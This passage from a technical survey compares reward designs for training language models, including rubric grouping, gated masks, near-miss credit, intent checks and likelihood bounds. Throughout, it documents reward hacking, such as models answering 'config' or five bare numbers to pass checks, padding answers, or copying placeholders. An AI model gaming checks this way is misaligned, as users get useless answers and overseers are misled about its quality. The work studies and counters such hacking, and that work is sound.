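| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
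| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that summing them had lost. Since the wording stayed the same, the way the criteria combine must account for at least part of the loss. ProRubric recovered only 1.9 points more, which is less than typical variation between runs, so any benefit from its rewritten paragraphs and failure clauses was too small for the experiment to detect in medicine.

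Partial credit, with the judge giving each group one of four levels, worked about as well as a strict yes or no. The overall score from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues had also tried, doesn't require any criteria to hold together, and it also matched ProRubric. None of these rewards gives separate credit for a criterion, and the evidence points to separate credit as the cause of the trouble. Results with 8 billion parameters were similar, with appropriateness of 29.5 for the sum, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for the overall score. When GPT-5.6-luna rescored the smaller model's answers, the sum again came last, but grouping the original criteria (22.4) and the overall score (21.6) were slightly ahead of ProRubric (20.3).

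The version with a single group of criteria turns the rubric into one all-or-nothing verdict, and this produced many ties. In 63% to 66% of its sets of responses, every response received the same reward. This version matched ProRubric on appropriateness but gained less coverage, as one would expect from a weaker learning signal.

Reweighting the criteria didn't help. The team tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave zero weight to formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but each criterion still earned credit separately.

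Halving the maximum length also barely changed appropriateness, though it made the average answer 42% shorter. This doesn't fully rule out length as a cause, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones (9,800 characters against 6,800) and scored almost 10 points higher on appropriateness.

The training data weren't the cause either. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection, without a reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation therefore gave better medical answers than any of the rewards in the table. But it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

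### Holding the policy close to the original

None of these runs penalised the policy for drifting from the original model. The team repeated the comparison with such a penalty, where a larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the original. Each cell gives appropriateness, then coverage.

| β | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
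| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

With the largest penalty, both policies returned to nearly the same appropriateness as the untrained model, and coverage rose by less than 2 points. The team concludes that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. At β = 0.01, however, ProRubric kept most of the original appropriateness and gained about 4 points of coverage, while the sum gained almost nothing and remained far below the untrained model. Before these tests, the team predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 10 points at β = 0.005 and at least 5 at β = 0.04. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so only the first prediction held.

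A developer who cares mainly about appropriateness would do better with the sum and a heavy penalty (49.3) than with ProRubric and no penalty (36.8). Grouping and the penalty seem to work best together.

### Science, dialogue and writing

The team also trained separate policies for science, general dialogue and writing. To compare the domains, they scored 200 answers from each on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

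| Domain | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric did better than the sum in every domain, but only the writing policy did better than the untrained model. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria worked as well as ProRubric. In science, grouping them, scoring them together or rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. ProRubric's rewriting therefore seems to matter more for science rubrics, whose criteria require real steps, such as deriving a threshold energy.

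The edits suggest why the domains differ. Under the sum, naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science. A policy can therefore raise its reward with empty mentions in medicine, but has to write out real content in science. In every domain, adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward, from 10.8 points in science to 22.7 in medicine, although such material makes an answer longer and less focused.

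This account doesn't explain the writing result, since the writing rubric also awarded 18.9 points for extra material. The domains differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the others average 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. Four domains aren't enough to tell which difference matters.

The Science results also show that the verdict can depend on how a judge weighs completeness against focus. The sum-trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused than the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, although it scored the policy lower on the four general criteria. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of the pairs it decided.

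Across seven benchmarks covering the four domains, ProRubric averaged 46.9 at 4 billion parameters, compared with 45.6 for the sum. At 8 billion, the averages were 52.2 and 50.4. ProRubric was slightly behind on ResearchQA, which tests how many relevant points an answer covers. A long list of loosely related facts helps on that benchmark, and grouping discourages such lists.

### What ProRubric leaves open

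ProRubric still adds up the credit from its groups, so a policy that fails to recognise an emergency can make up some of the loss with a thorough account of possible causes. In the car accident example, the causes are worth 118 points and the emergency 59. An answer that passes every group except the emergency one earns 0.75, and one that passes only the emergency group earns 0.25. ProRubric reduces the number of units that can compensate for one another from 32 to 4, but it ranks these two answers in the same order as a weighted sum would.

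Grouping the criteria stopped the reward for naming things, but it still rewarded extra material at least as much as summing them did. In one test, the team added unrequested content to medical answers, either at the end or within the text. On the 35 cases they could compare fairly, the summed reward rose by 41 and 40 points respectively, and ProRubric's reward rose by 49 and 52.

This helps to explain why ProRubric's appropriateness, at 36.8, remained 17 points below the untrained model's. The untrained model scores well partly because its answers are short and cautious, which leaves little room to bury the advice, but it fails most of the rubric's requirements. Judges disagreed when they compared the two models' answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's in 67% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

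Adding a missing criterion helped about as much as grouping did. The team appended one fixed criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 for the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 for ProRubric, without lowering coverage. The team left the criterion out of ProRubric itself because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The gain is still consistent with the rival explanation that rubrics fail because they leave out important things.

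### Masking the reward when an essential criterion fails

Instead of grouping all the criteria, a developer can mark a few as essential and cancel the whole reward when one of them fails, as Yu and colleagues do in their gated reward for questions about images. Each criterion has a weight wₖ and a score sₖ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

M × F × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)

The content mask M is the gate, and it is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or gets partial scores on two or more. A score below 0.5 is a failure, and a score of at least 0.5 but less than 1 is partial. The format mask F is 0 if the response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages.

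Before applying the mask, Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group of responses. Some checkers, such as those that measure how closely a copied text matches the original, give scores above 0.9 whether a response has one mistake or ten, so without rescaling their scores would hardly affect the ranking. If every score in the group is above a threshold, the method stretches the scores to span 0.5 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

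Combining this rescaling with the mask has a side effect that the formulas imply but the experiments don't examine. Only the best response on a criterion scores 1 after rescaling, so a response that comes a close second on two essential criteria has two partial scores and gets a reward of 0. If every response fails a criterion, for example with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, rescaling turns these into 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the best of the three passes the mask if it meets the other essential criteria. This prevents some ties, but it also rewards a response for failing by less than the others.

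The comparison with rewarding correct answers alone doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, and it has two other weaknesses. Yu and colleagues trained only on questions for which at least one of eight trial responses got no credit on an essential criterion, and a mask matters most on those questions. For each method, they also used scores on the same 15 benchmarks to choose which version of the model to report, which makes small gains harder to trust.

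*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, applies the same idea within groups of criteria, or dimensions. It scores each dimension from −1 to 1, but replaces that score with a penalty if the agent violates any of the dimension's non-negotiable criteria. The reward is a weighted average of the dimensions, so a high score on one can still offset a penalty on another. If the penalty were −1 and the agent scored 1 on two other dimensions of equal weight, it would still earn 1/3, more than an agent that scored 0.3 on all three.

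### Credit for near misses

The mask and ProRubric both make the reward stricter, which makes ties more likely. *ScopeIF* makes the reward less strict by giving some credit for near misses, in addition to a larger jump in reward for each fully satisfied constraint.

The calculation has three steps. For a constraint with a numerical range, such as a word limit, the method first divides the distance between the response and the range by the typical size of the range, which gives a violation v. The credit for that measurement is then

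e^(−3v)

If a constraint covers several parts of a response, such as every paragraph, the method takes the geometric mean of their credits, so one badly wrong paragraph lowers the credit a great deal. Finally, if m of n constraints hold and the others have an average credit of g, the reward is

R = (m + g) / n

Suppose a response to the heat-pump instruction has 132 words against a limit of 120 and four bullets instead of three, but meets the third constraint by using the word "subsidy" twice. The typical size for a maximum is half the limit, here 60 words, so v = 12/60 = 0.2 and the credit is 0.55. For the bullets, v = 1/3 and the credit is 0.37. The average credit is 0.46, so the reward is (1 + 0.46)/3 = 0.49. The plain average would give 0.33, the same as for a response with 500 words and no bullets.

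The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same instructions under four rewards. The table shows an average over four benchmarks and the percentage of responses that satisfied every constraint in the team's own test of 1,000 instructions.

| Reward | 4B, average | 4B, all satisfied | 8B, average | 8B, all satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.6 | 5.2 | 42.2 | 7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 47.3 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 14.2 |
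| Average of verdicts | 50.0 | 12.8 | 53.3 | 17.7 |
| Average of graded credits | 51.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 16.0 |
| ScopeIF | 52.8 | 15.3 | 55.2 | 19.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward directly optimises what the "all satisfied" columns measure, yet it produced fewer fully compliant responses than any other reward. This is probably because of ties, where two responses in a group receive the same reward. The share of ties fell sharply from the all-or-nothing reward to the average, and again to ScopeIF.

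Near-miss credit helped reliably only when combined with the jump. With the graded credits averaged and no jump, the larger model produced fewer fully compliant responses than with ordinary verdicts (16.0% against 17.7%), perhaps because several near misses could outweigh a full success. Adding the jump raised the figure to 19.6%. These differences are small enough that repeated runs could change them.

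Most of the benefit came from constraints that apply to particular parts of a response, such as the last sentence of every paragraph. For the smaller model, ScopeIF raised the success rate on such nested constraints from 48.7% with the average to 56.3%, but only from 63.1% to 65.6% on constraints that cover the whole response. A response rarely satisfies a nested constraint in every place at once, so a yes-or-no verdict seldom reflects improvement.

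The method requires constraints whose violations it can measure. It treats a constraint that is either met or not, such as ending with a given phrase, as a count that should equal one, so a failure has v = 1 and gets a credit of 0.05. If naming the most serious risk in an article were scored this way, a note about traffic noise and a note about a smaller chemical spill would both get 0.05, although a reader would consider the second much closer to the truth.

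## Answers that pass every check and ignore the request

Grouping criteria, masking the reward and paying for near misses all change how verdicts combine. None of these changes helps when no verdict covers the request itself, which is the usual situation when developers train a model on constraints that programs can check. The heat-pump instruction asked for an explanation in at most 120 words, with exactly three bullet points, the word "subsidy" at least twice and a friendly tone. This response passes all four checks:

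- Subsidy!
- Subsidy!
- Have a lovely day!

A proper explanation of heat pumps that meets the constraints gets the same four verdicts, (1, 1, 1, 1). Any reward computed from the verdicts alone, R = f(v₁, …, vₘ), therefore gives the two responses the same score. This is true of the average, the all-or-nothing reward, the product and a gate on any of the constraints. The useless response has no failed constraint to make up for, so this is not compensation. To tell the two apart, the developer has to add information about the request to the reward.

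Even when a short answer and a proper one get the same score for passing every check, training can move a model away from proper answers, because a longer answer has more chances to break a constraint. Suppose a constraint applies to every sentence, and each sentence satisfies it with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A ten-sentence answer then passes 60% of the time and a one-sentence answer 95% of the time. If passing gives a reward of 1 and failing gives 0, the one-sentence answer gets 0.35 more on average, so training pushes the policy towards it, although nobody asked for a short answer.

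### What training on checks alone produces

Pyatkin and colleagues saw the effect in an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. After GRPO training on checkable constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the rest of the prompt. On both benchmarks, the model's responses from before GRPO training got higher ratings. They conclude that training with verifiable rewards leads a model to prioritize the constraints over the task.

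One of their examples is a word problem about a flower shop that wants to maximise its profit. The constraints required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted sections. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never tried to solve the problem. Because the policy will write at length if a constraint requires it, a developer who monitors only the length of the answers would miss such a case.

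Answers shrink when there is no minimum length. In the run where the median answer of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 114 words to 18, Goldstein and colleagues found that 28.5% of completions scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words after 180 training steps, and 38% did after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911–1912, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered "China" and earned full reward, even under this run's all-or-nothing rule.

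Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern when the reward was the average of the verdicts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, and Tulu 3 8B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request from 1 to 10, ignoring the constraints. Averaged over the five settings, the share of IFBench prompts with every constraint satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

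Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the untrained models. Answers under these constraints also became much shorter. In one example, a user asked what a piece of code does and required that no word appear more than five times. The untrained model explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and got 7 out of 10. After training, the model answered "config", which also passed, and got 1.

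Training on constraints can also hurt performance on tasks that have none. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a reward that required every constraint to pass, and tested them on competition mathematics problems. As training went on, more responses opened with a bare answer instead of a step-by-step derivation, and the models solved fewer of the problems even with 32 attempts at each. When Wei and colleagues controlled how a response opened, the choice of opening changed the success rate. The models had probably kept much of their mathematical ability but were starting their answers in the wrong way.

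This also made the next stage of training harder. When Wei and colleagues trained one of these models on mathematics, the share of problems with both successful and failed attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. By then the model solved almost half of the problems every time and failed nearly all the rest every time, so it had little left to learn from. Wei and colleagues ran each setting only once.

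### Leading models and OLMo 3

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same failure in the leading companies' models. Each model answered IFBench requests with and without the added constraint, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers. All the models answered well without the constraint. Adding it lowered their ratings, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

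DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantive explanation, which received an average rating of 9.33. When the same request also required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and the rating fell to 2.00. IFBench counts this response as a success. Artificial Analysis, an organisation that ranks AI models, uses the IFBench constraint score as its only measure of instruction following, so such a response would raise a model's ranking.

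This comparison can't show what caused the failure, because the companies' training methods differ in many ways. OLMo 3, an open family of models, allows a closer comparison, because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions were trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In all three pairs of versions that Yoon and colleagues tested, the one from after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not account for the whole decline.

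### Adding a preference model

The remedy that Pyatkin and colleagues propose is to add a reward model that rates the answer as a whole. Let V be the sum of the verdicts and S the reward model's score. The combined reward is

V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7

V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less

V if V is 0

They chose 7 because it is close to the reward model's average score. After 1,100 training steps, the model satisfied fewer constraints than with checks alone but kept nearly all of its general quality.

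| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward therefore kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The formula may explain why. If each verdict is worth 1, a good answer earns 1.5 more than a poor one with the same verdicts. On an instruction with two constraints, a good answer that satisfies one of them earns 2, while a poor answer that satisfies both earns 1.5. Quality can now make up for a missed constraint, whereas the training was meant to prevent satisfied constraints from making up for poor quality. The shorter run may also explain part of the gap, since the paper's runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps.

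Even a poor answer gets some reward. With one constraint, the answer "config" would get 0.5 and a good explanation that breaks the constraint would get 0, so when most responses in a group fail the check, training still makes the useless answer more likely. Goldstein and colleagues add that such a reward model rates general quality and doesn't separate doing the task from meeting the constraints.

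### A yes-or-no check on the request

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a check called IntentCheck, in which a judge decides whether the response does what the user wanted. The judge sees the response and the instruction without its strict constraints, and gives a single yes or no. It must answer no if any required part is missing, the reasoning contradicts itself or the content is unsafe. The response earns a reward of 1 if it passes IntentCheck and meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise.

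This is a gate with the request as its anchor, which is a natural choice because all the constraints presuppose the request. A developer could keep the gate and replace the all-or-nothing rule with an average of the constraints, but Guo and colleagues don't test that version.

They chose training instructions to reduce the ties that an all-or-nothing reward produces. A 32-billion-parameter model tried each instruction eight times, and they kept only the instructions it passed one to four times. They discarded 10,772 instructions that it failed every time, and the final training set had 3,625. Including the hardest instructions in training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 83.7% to 79.1%.

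Hacking is measured with a separate set of instructions that invite a shortcut, called trip wires. For example, one asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as the format. A model that copies the placeholder instead of writing a title sets off the trip wire. Others catch lists with dummy entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of these instructions on which the response matches at least one of these shortcut patterns.

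The trip wires never affect the reward. If they did, the policy would learn to avoid the listed patterns, and the hack rate would no longer show whether the policy was still taking shortcuts.

Adding IntentCheck lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate peaked at 65.74% in a run that checked responses only with programs, without a judge. One response from training without IntentCheck shows the kind of hack the trip wires are meant to detect. The user asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative, and wanted the answer in capitals with at least two phrases in italics. The model wrote "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with the repeated placeholders in italics.

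Removing IntentCheck also raised the IFEval score to 90.0%, compared with 80.2% to 87.4% for the four models with it. Someone who looked only at IFEval would therefore have chosen the version that hacks more. Penalising the policy for drifting from the original model didn't prevent hacking when IntentCheck was missing.

The trip wires probably underestimate the problem because they detect only shortcuts that someone anticipated. A one-word answer like "China" matches none of the four kinds of pattern. The remaining 7.60% is also not negligible, since these instructions are easy to answer honestly.

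### Scoring the content

Goldstein and colleagues turn the request into constraints. In their training set, LIFT-Train, each instruction asks for a document on a topic, usually with an outline, and attaches constraints to particular sections. For a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must trace the tournament's origins, explain its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Programs check the language and the word count, and a judge checks the content of that section alone. The outline counts for 10% of the score, and the other constraints share the rest.

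When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on this reward, its median answer stayed between 389 and 534 words. The share of completions that scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words stayed at 0%, compared with 38% when the same model was trained on checks alone. The tasks partly explain this difference, because several sections on a topic would hardly fit in 30 words. The run on instructions without an outline is better evidence, and answers did not shrink there either.

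A response with perfect formatting and no meaningful content could score well above zero, although Goldstein and colleagues write that it would score close to zero. Formatting earns 10% of the reward, but the other 90% covers language, keyword and letter-case constraints as well as content. If a document has as many of these constraints as content constraints, a policy could copy the outline, fill each section with empty sentences that meet them, and earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A document with real content can earn 1, so the reward still favours writing one.

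The content verdicts are also unreliable. On 305 responses that people had labelled, the judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of its verdicts that are right with the share of cases it finds, averaged over satisfied and unsatisfied constraints. The judge rarely rejected a good section, but it passed 45 of the 78 sections that people had rejected.

The table shows the change in each benchmark score after 180 steps, in points out of 100. AdvancedIF scores responses against expert-written rubrics. LIFT-Bench is the benchmark version of LIFT-Train and has 784 documents for the model to write.

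| Benchmark | Before training | Checks only | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each reward mostly improved the skill it measured. Scoring the content avoided the small losses on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench but barely improved the model's ability to follow the constraints in IFBench. Changes of less than a point are too small to rank the two methods, so the main evidence for LIFT-Train is the length and content of the answers.

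Strong models rarely fail the content constraints in LIFT-Bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered with five bare numbers on IFBench, averaged 0.87 on LIFT-Bench, the second-highest score among 17 models. LIFT-Bench specifies what each section must cover, so a model that prioritizes constraints over the request still has to write the content. The failure on IFBench seems to depend on how the instruction separates the request from the constraints, rather than on whether the model can do the task.

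### The term that the checks leave out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what a constraint reward omits. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. The probability that y is the right response to the whole instruction is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

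The first term measures how well the response satisfies the constraints, which the checkers approximate. The second measures how likely the response would be if the user had sent only the request. The response "config" scores well on the first term and badly on the second, because people asked to explain code almost never reply with one word. A reward made only of constraint verdicts omits the second term.

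GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't supply the missing term, because it compares the policy with that model's responses to the whole instruction, constraints included. When the penalty was high enough for Qwen3-1.7B to keep its original quality score of 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

The second term is easy to estimate, since the original model can give the probability of any text. Yoon and colleagues take the average over the tokens of the response:

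ℓ = (1 / number of tokens) × the sum of log π_ref(token | request, earlier tokens)

where π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. The value is never above 0, and a value closer to 0 means more predictable text. The plain sum would be a poor reward, because every extra token makes it more negative, so it would favour the very short answers that the method is supposed to prevent.

### Why rewarding likelihood directly fails

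The average has a different weakness. Repetition can raise it, because repeated text is very predictable. Suppose a ten-token phrase has an average log probability of −2 the first time and −0.05 each later time. Writing the phrase ten times raises the score from −2 to (−2 − 9 × 0.05) / 10, or −0.245, although the reader learns nothing more.

Yoon and colleagues tested a reward that added 0.1 × e^ℓ to the average verdict whenever at least one constraint held. Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself. Its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct pairs among neighbouring tokens fell from 71% to 18%. The average log probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68 as intended, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 the model reached when trained on checks alone.

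Their method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the original model writes one response to the full instruction and one to the request alone. The method computes ℓ for both, always given only the request. The response to the full instruction sets a lower bound ℓ₀, which marks how well the model dealt with the request before training. The response to the request alone sets an upper bound ℓ₁, which marks how predictable a natural answer is. With v as the average verdict, the reward is

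v if ℓ is below ℓ₀

v + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above 0

0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

If the lower bound happens to be higher than the upper one, the response earns v up to ℓ₁ and 0 beyond it.

Here is how four responses to an instruction with one constraint would fare if the bounds were −1.5 and −0.9.

| Response | ℓ | Checks only | Likelihood bonus | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, constraint met | −1.2 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
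| One-word answer, constraint met | −5.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Repeated phrase, constraint met | −0.25 | 1 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Full answer, constraint broken | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only CALIF ranks the full answer that meets the constraint highest, but it still rewards the one-word answer. In a GRPO group of these four responses, the full answer gets an advantage of +1.09 and the one-word answer +0.90, so both become more probable. If the group instead held three full answers that meet the constraint and a one-word answer, the one-word answer would get −1.73. The bonus therefore discourages one-word answers mainly in groups where nearly every response meets the constraint.

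This may explain why the size of the bonus hardly mattered when Yoon and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1. Every value improved constraint satisfaction and preserved the original quality. In a group where every response passes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, as it did with the small auxiliary weights in the mathematics experiments.

Averaged over the five settings, the results were as follows.

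| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Checks only | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.6 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction and lost no quality. Both bounds were necessary. Qwen3-1.7B's quality score was 4.01 with the full method, 3.51 without the upper bound, and 2.16 without the lower bound, the same as with checks alone. Basing the bounds on eight sample responses instead of one changed little.

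The improvement also carried over to constraints that the training didn't cover. On AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, CALIF beat the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checks alone did so in 14.

A quality of 4.6 out of 10 is still low, and the method isn't designed to raise it, because the untrained model supplies both bounds of the likelihood range. Likelihood also measures how typical an answer is, not whether it is true, so a fluent but wrong explanation of heat pumps could fall inside the range and earn the bonus.

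### What each remedy costs

The table compares each remedy's results with those of training without it. The figures come from different models and benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Extra work in training | Constraint following | Answering the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Pyatkin and colleagues) | An 8-billion-parameter model scores each response | IFBench +4.5, instead of +19.1 | AlpacaEval 2 −1.9, instead of −12.2 |
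| Intent check (Guo and colleagues) | A judge reads each response | IFEval at least 2.6 points lower than without it | Hack rate 7.6%, instead of 14.5% |
| Scored content (Goldstein and colleagues) | New instructions, and a judge for each content constraint | IFBench +0.8, instead of +16.0 | AdvancedIF +0.9, instead of −1.8 |
| Likelihood range (Yoon and colleagues) | The original model reads each response once more | IFBench +7.7, instead of +18.0 | Quality +0.1, instead of −1.6 |

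Every remedy gives up some constraint following, which is to be expected if part of the gain without it came from useless answers.

The likelihood range takes the least extra compute, because GRPO software usually already keeps the original model in memory for the drift penalty. A judge takes much more. Guo and colleagues used eight GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter model and eight more to run the judge. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced hacking almost as much as the 32-billion one, but the trained model's average over 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.0 to 64.7.

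Yoon and colleagues also compared a judge with CALIF. They kept the bonus of 0.1 but awarded it when a judge rated the response above the average rating. The judge was either the untrained model or Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Starting model | Bonus based on | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Likelihood range | 29.8 | 5.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Its own ratings | 28.1 | 4.64 |
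| Tulu 3 8B | The larger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Likelihood range | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Its own ratings | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | The larger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 |

The larger judge produced slightly better answers than the likelihood range, but they satisfied constraints two or three points less often. The quality scores are biased toward the judges, which used the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation. The likelihood range looks like the better choice for a developer with little computing power. A developer who needs correct answers has to judge them somehow, because none of the signals that take little compute measures correctness.

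### Constraints that do not suit the request

Some of the lost quality may come from the constraints rather than the training. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, which can't be a good recipe. They designed the constraints so that a program could check them, and admit that some may seem "unnatural or contrived". A model that writes a worse recipe to obey such a constraint may be doing what the user asked.

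The way researchers measure quality adds to the problem. The judges in these studies rate a response against the request alone, and their instructions ask for depth, so an answer loses points for being short even when a constraint requires it. Some constraints forbid answering the request. One in IFBench reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and 3 of the 29 constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training tell the model to copy the text instead of carrying out the request. A response that follows such a constraint perfectly would get a very low quality rating.

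Shorter answers can also be improvements, since some users want concise ones. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of instructions for scientific tasks, reports a training run in which the gains came mostly from constraints that penalise extra text, such as length limits and forbidden words. The trained model stopped earlier and compressed the content, but it still did the task.

Developers can screen out some unsuitable pairs of requests and constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues had people check every prompt in IFBench so that, for example, no request for a summary came with a constraint about code. For their training data, they describe a check for constraints that contradict one another, but not for constraints that clash with the request. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with constraints, uses a judge to decide whether each constraint actually restricts the output, concerns a different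 topic from the task, and fits the type of output. These checks would catch a code constraint on a poem, but they would probably miss the tiramisu recipe, because a ban on repeated words does apply to a recipe.

Yoon and colleagues' results show that unsuitable constraints can't explain most of the loss. On prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training, training on checks alone lowered quality by an average of 1.26 points, even though the untrained model had met the same constraints with better answers. With CALIF, quality on these prompts rose by 0.01.

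On prompts where the model failed the constraints before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with checks alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. If the two sets of prompts were equally hard, obeying the constraints would account for only about a seventh of the larger drop. But the checks-only set was probably harder, because training on checks alone led the model to pass many more prompts, and the additional ones likely include the constraints that leave the least room for a good answer.

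## Errors by judges and gaps in the list of criteria

Every structured reward depends on verdicts, which can be wrong, and on a list of criteria, which can be incomplete. A reward made only of format checks is an extreme case of an incomplete list, because it doesn't check whether the response does what the user asked, but a rubric of 30 criteria can have gaps too. A better judge gives fewer wrong verdicts, but it can't penalise a failing that isn't on the list.

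### Four training runs and a panel of judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments that separate judge errors from gaps in the criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge accepted. In each field they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same. A panel of three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the responses.

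The panel looked for judging errors by scoring the same responses against the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in scores comes from the judging. It looked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing answers from the trained and untrained models twice, once with the rubric and once without it. If the preference reverses, a weak judge can't be the reason, because the same panel made both comparisons.

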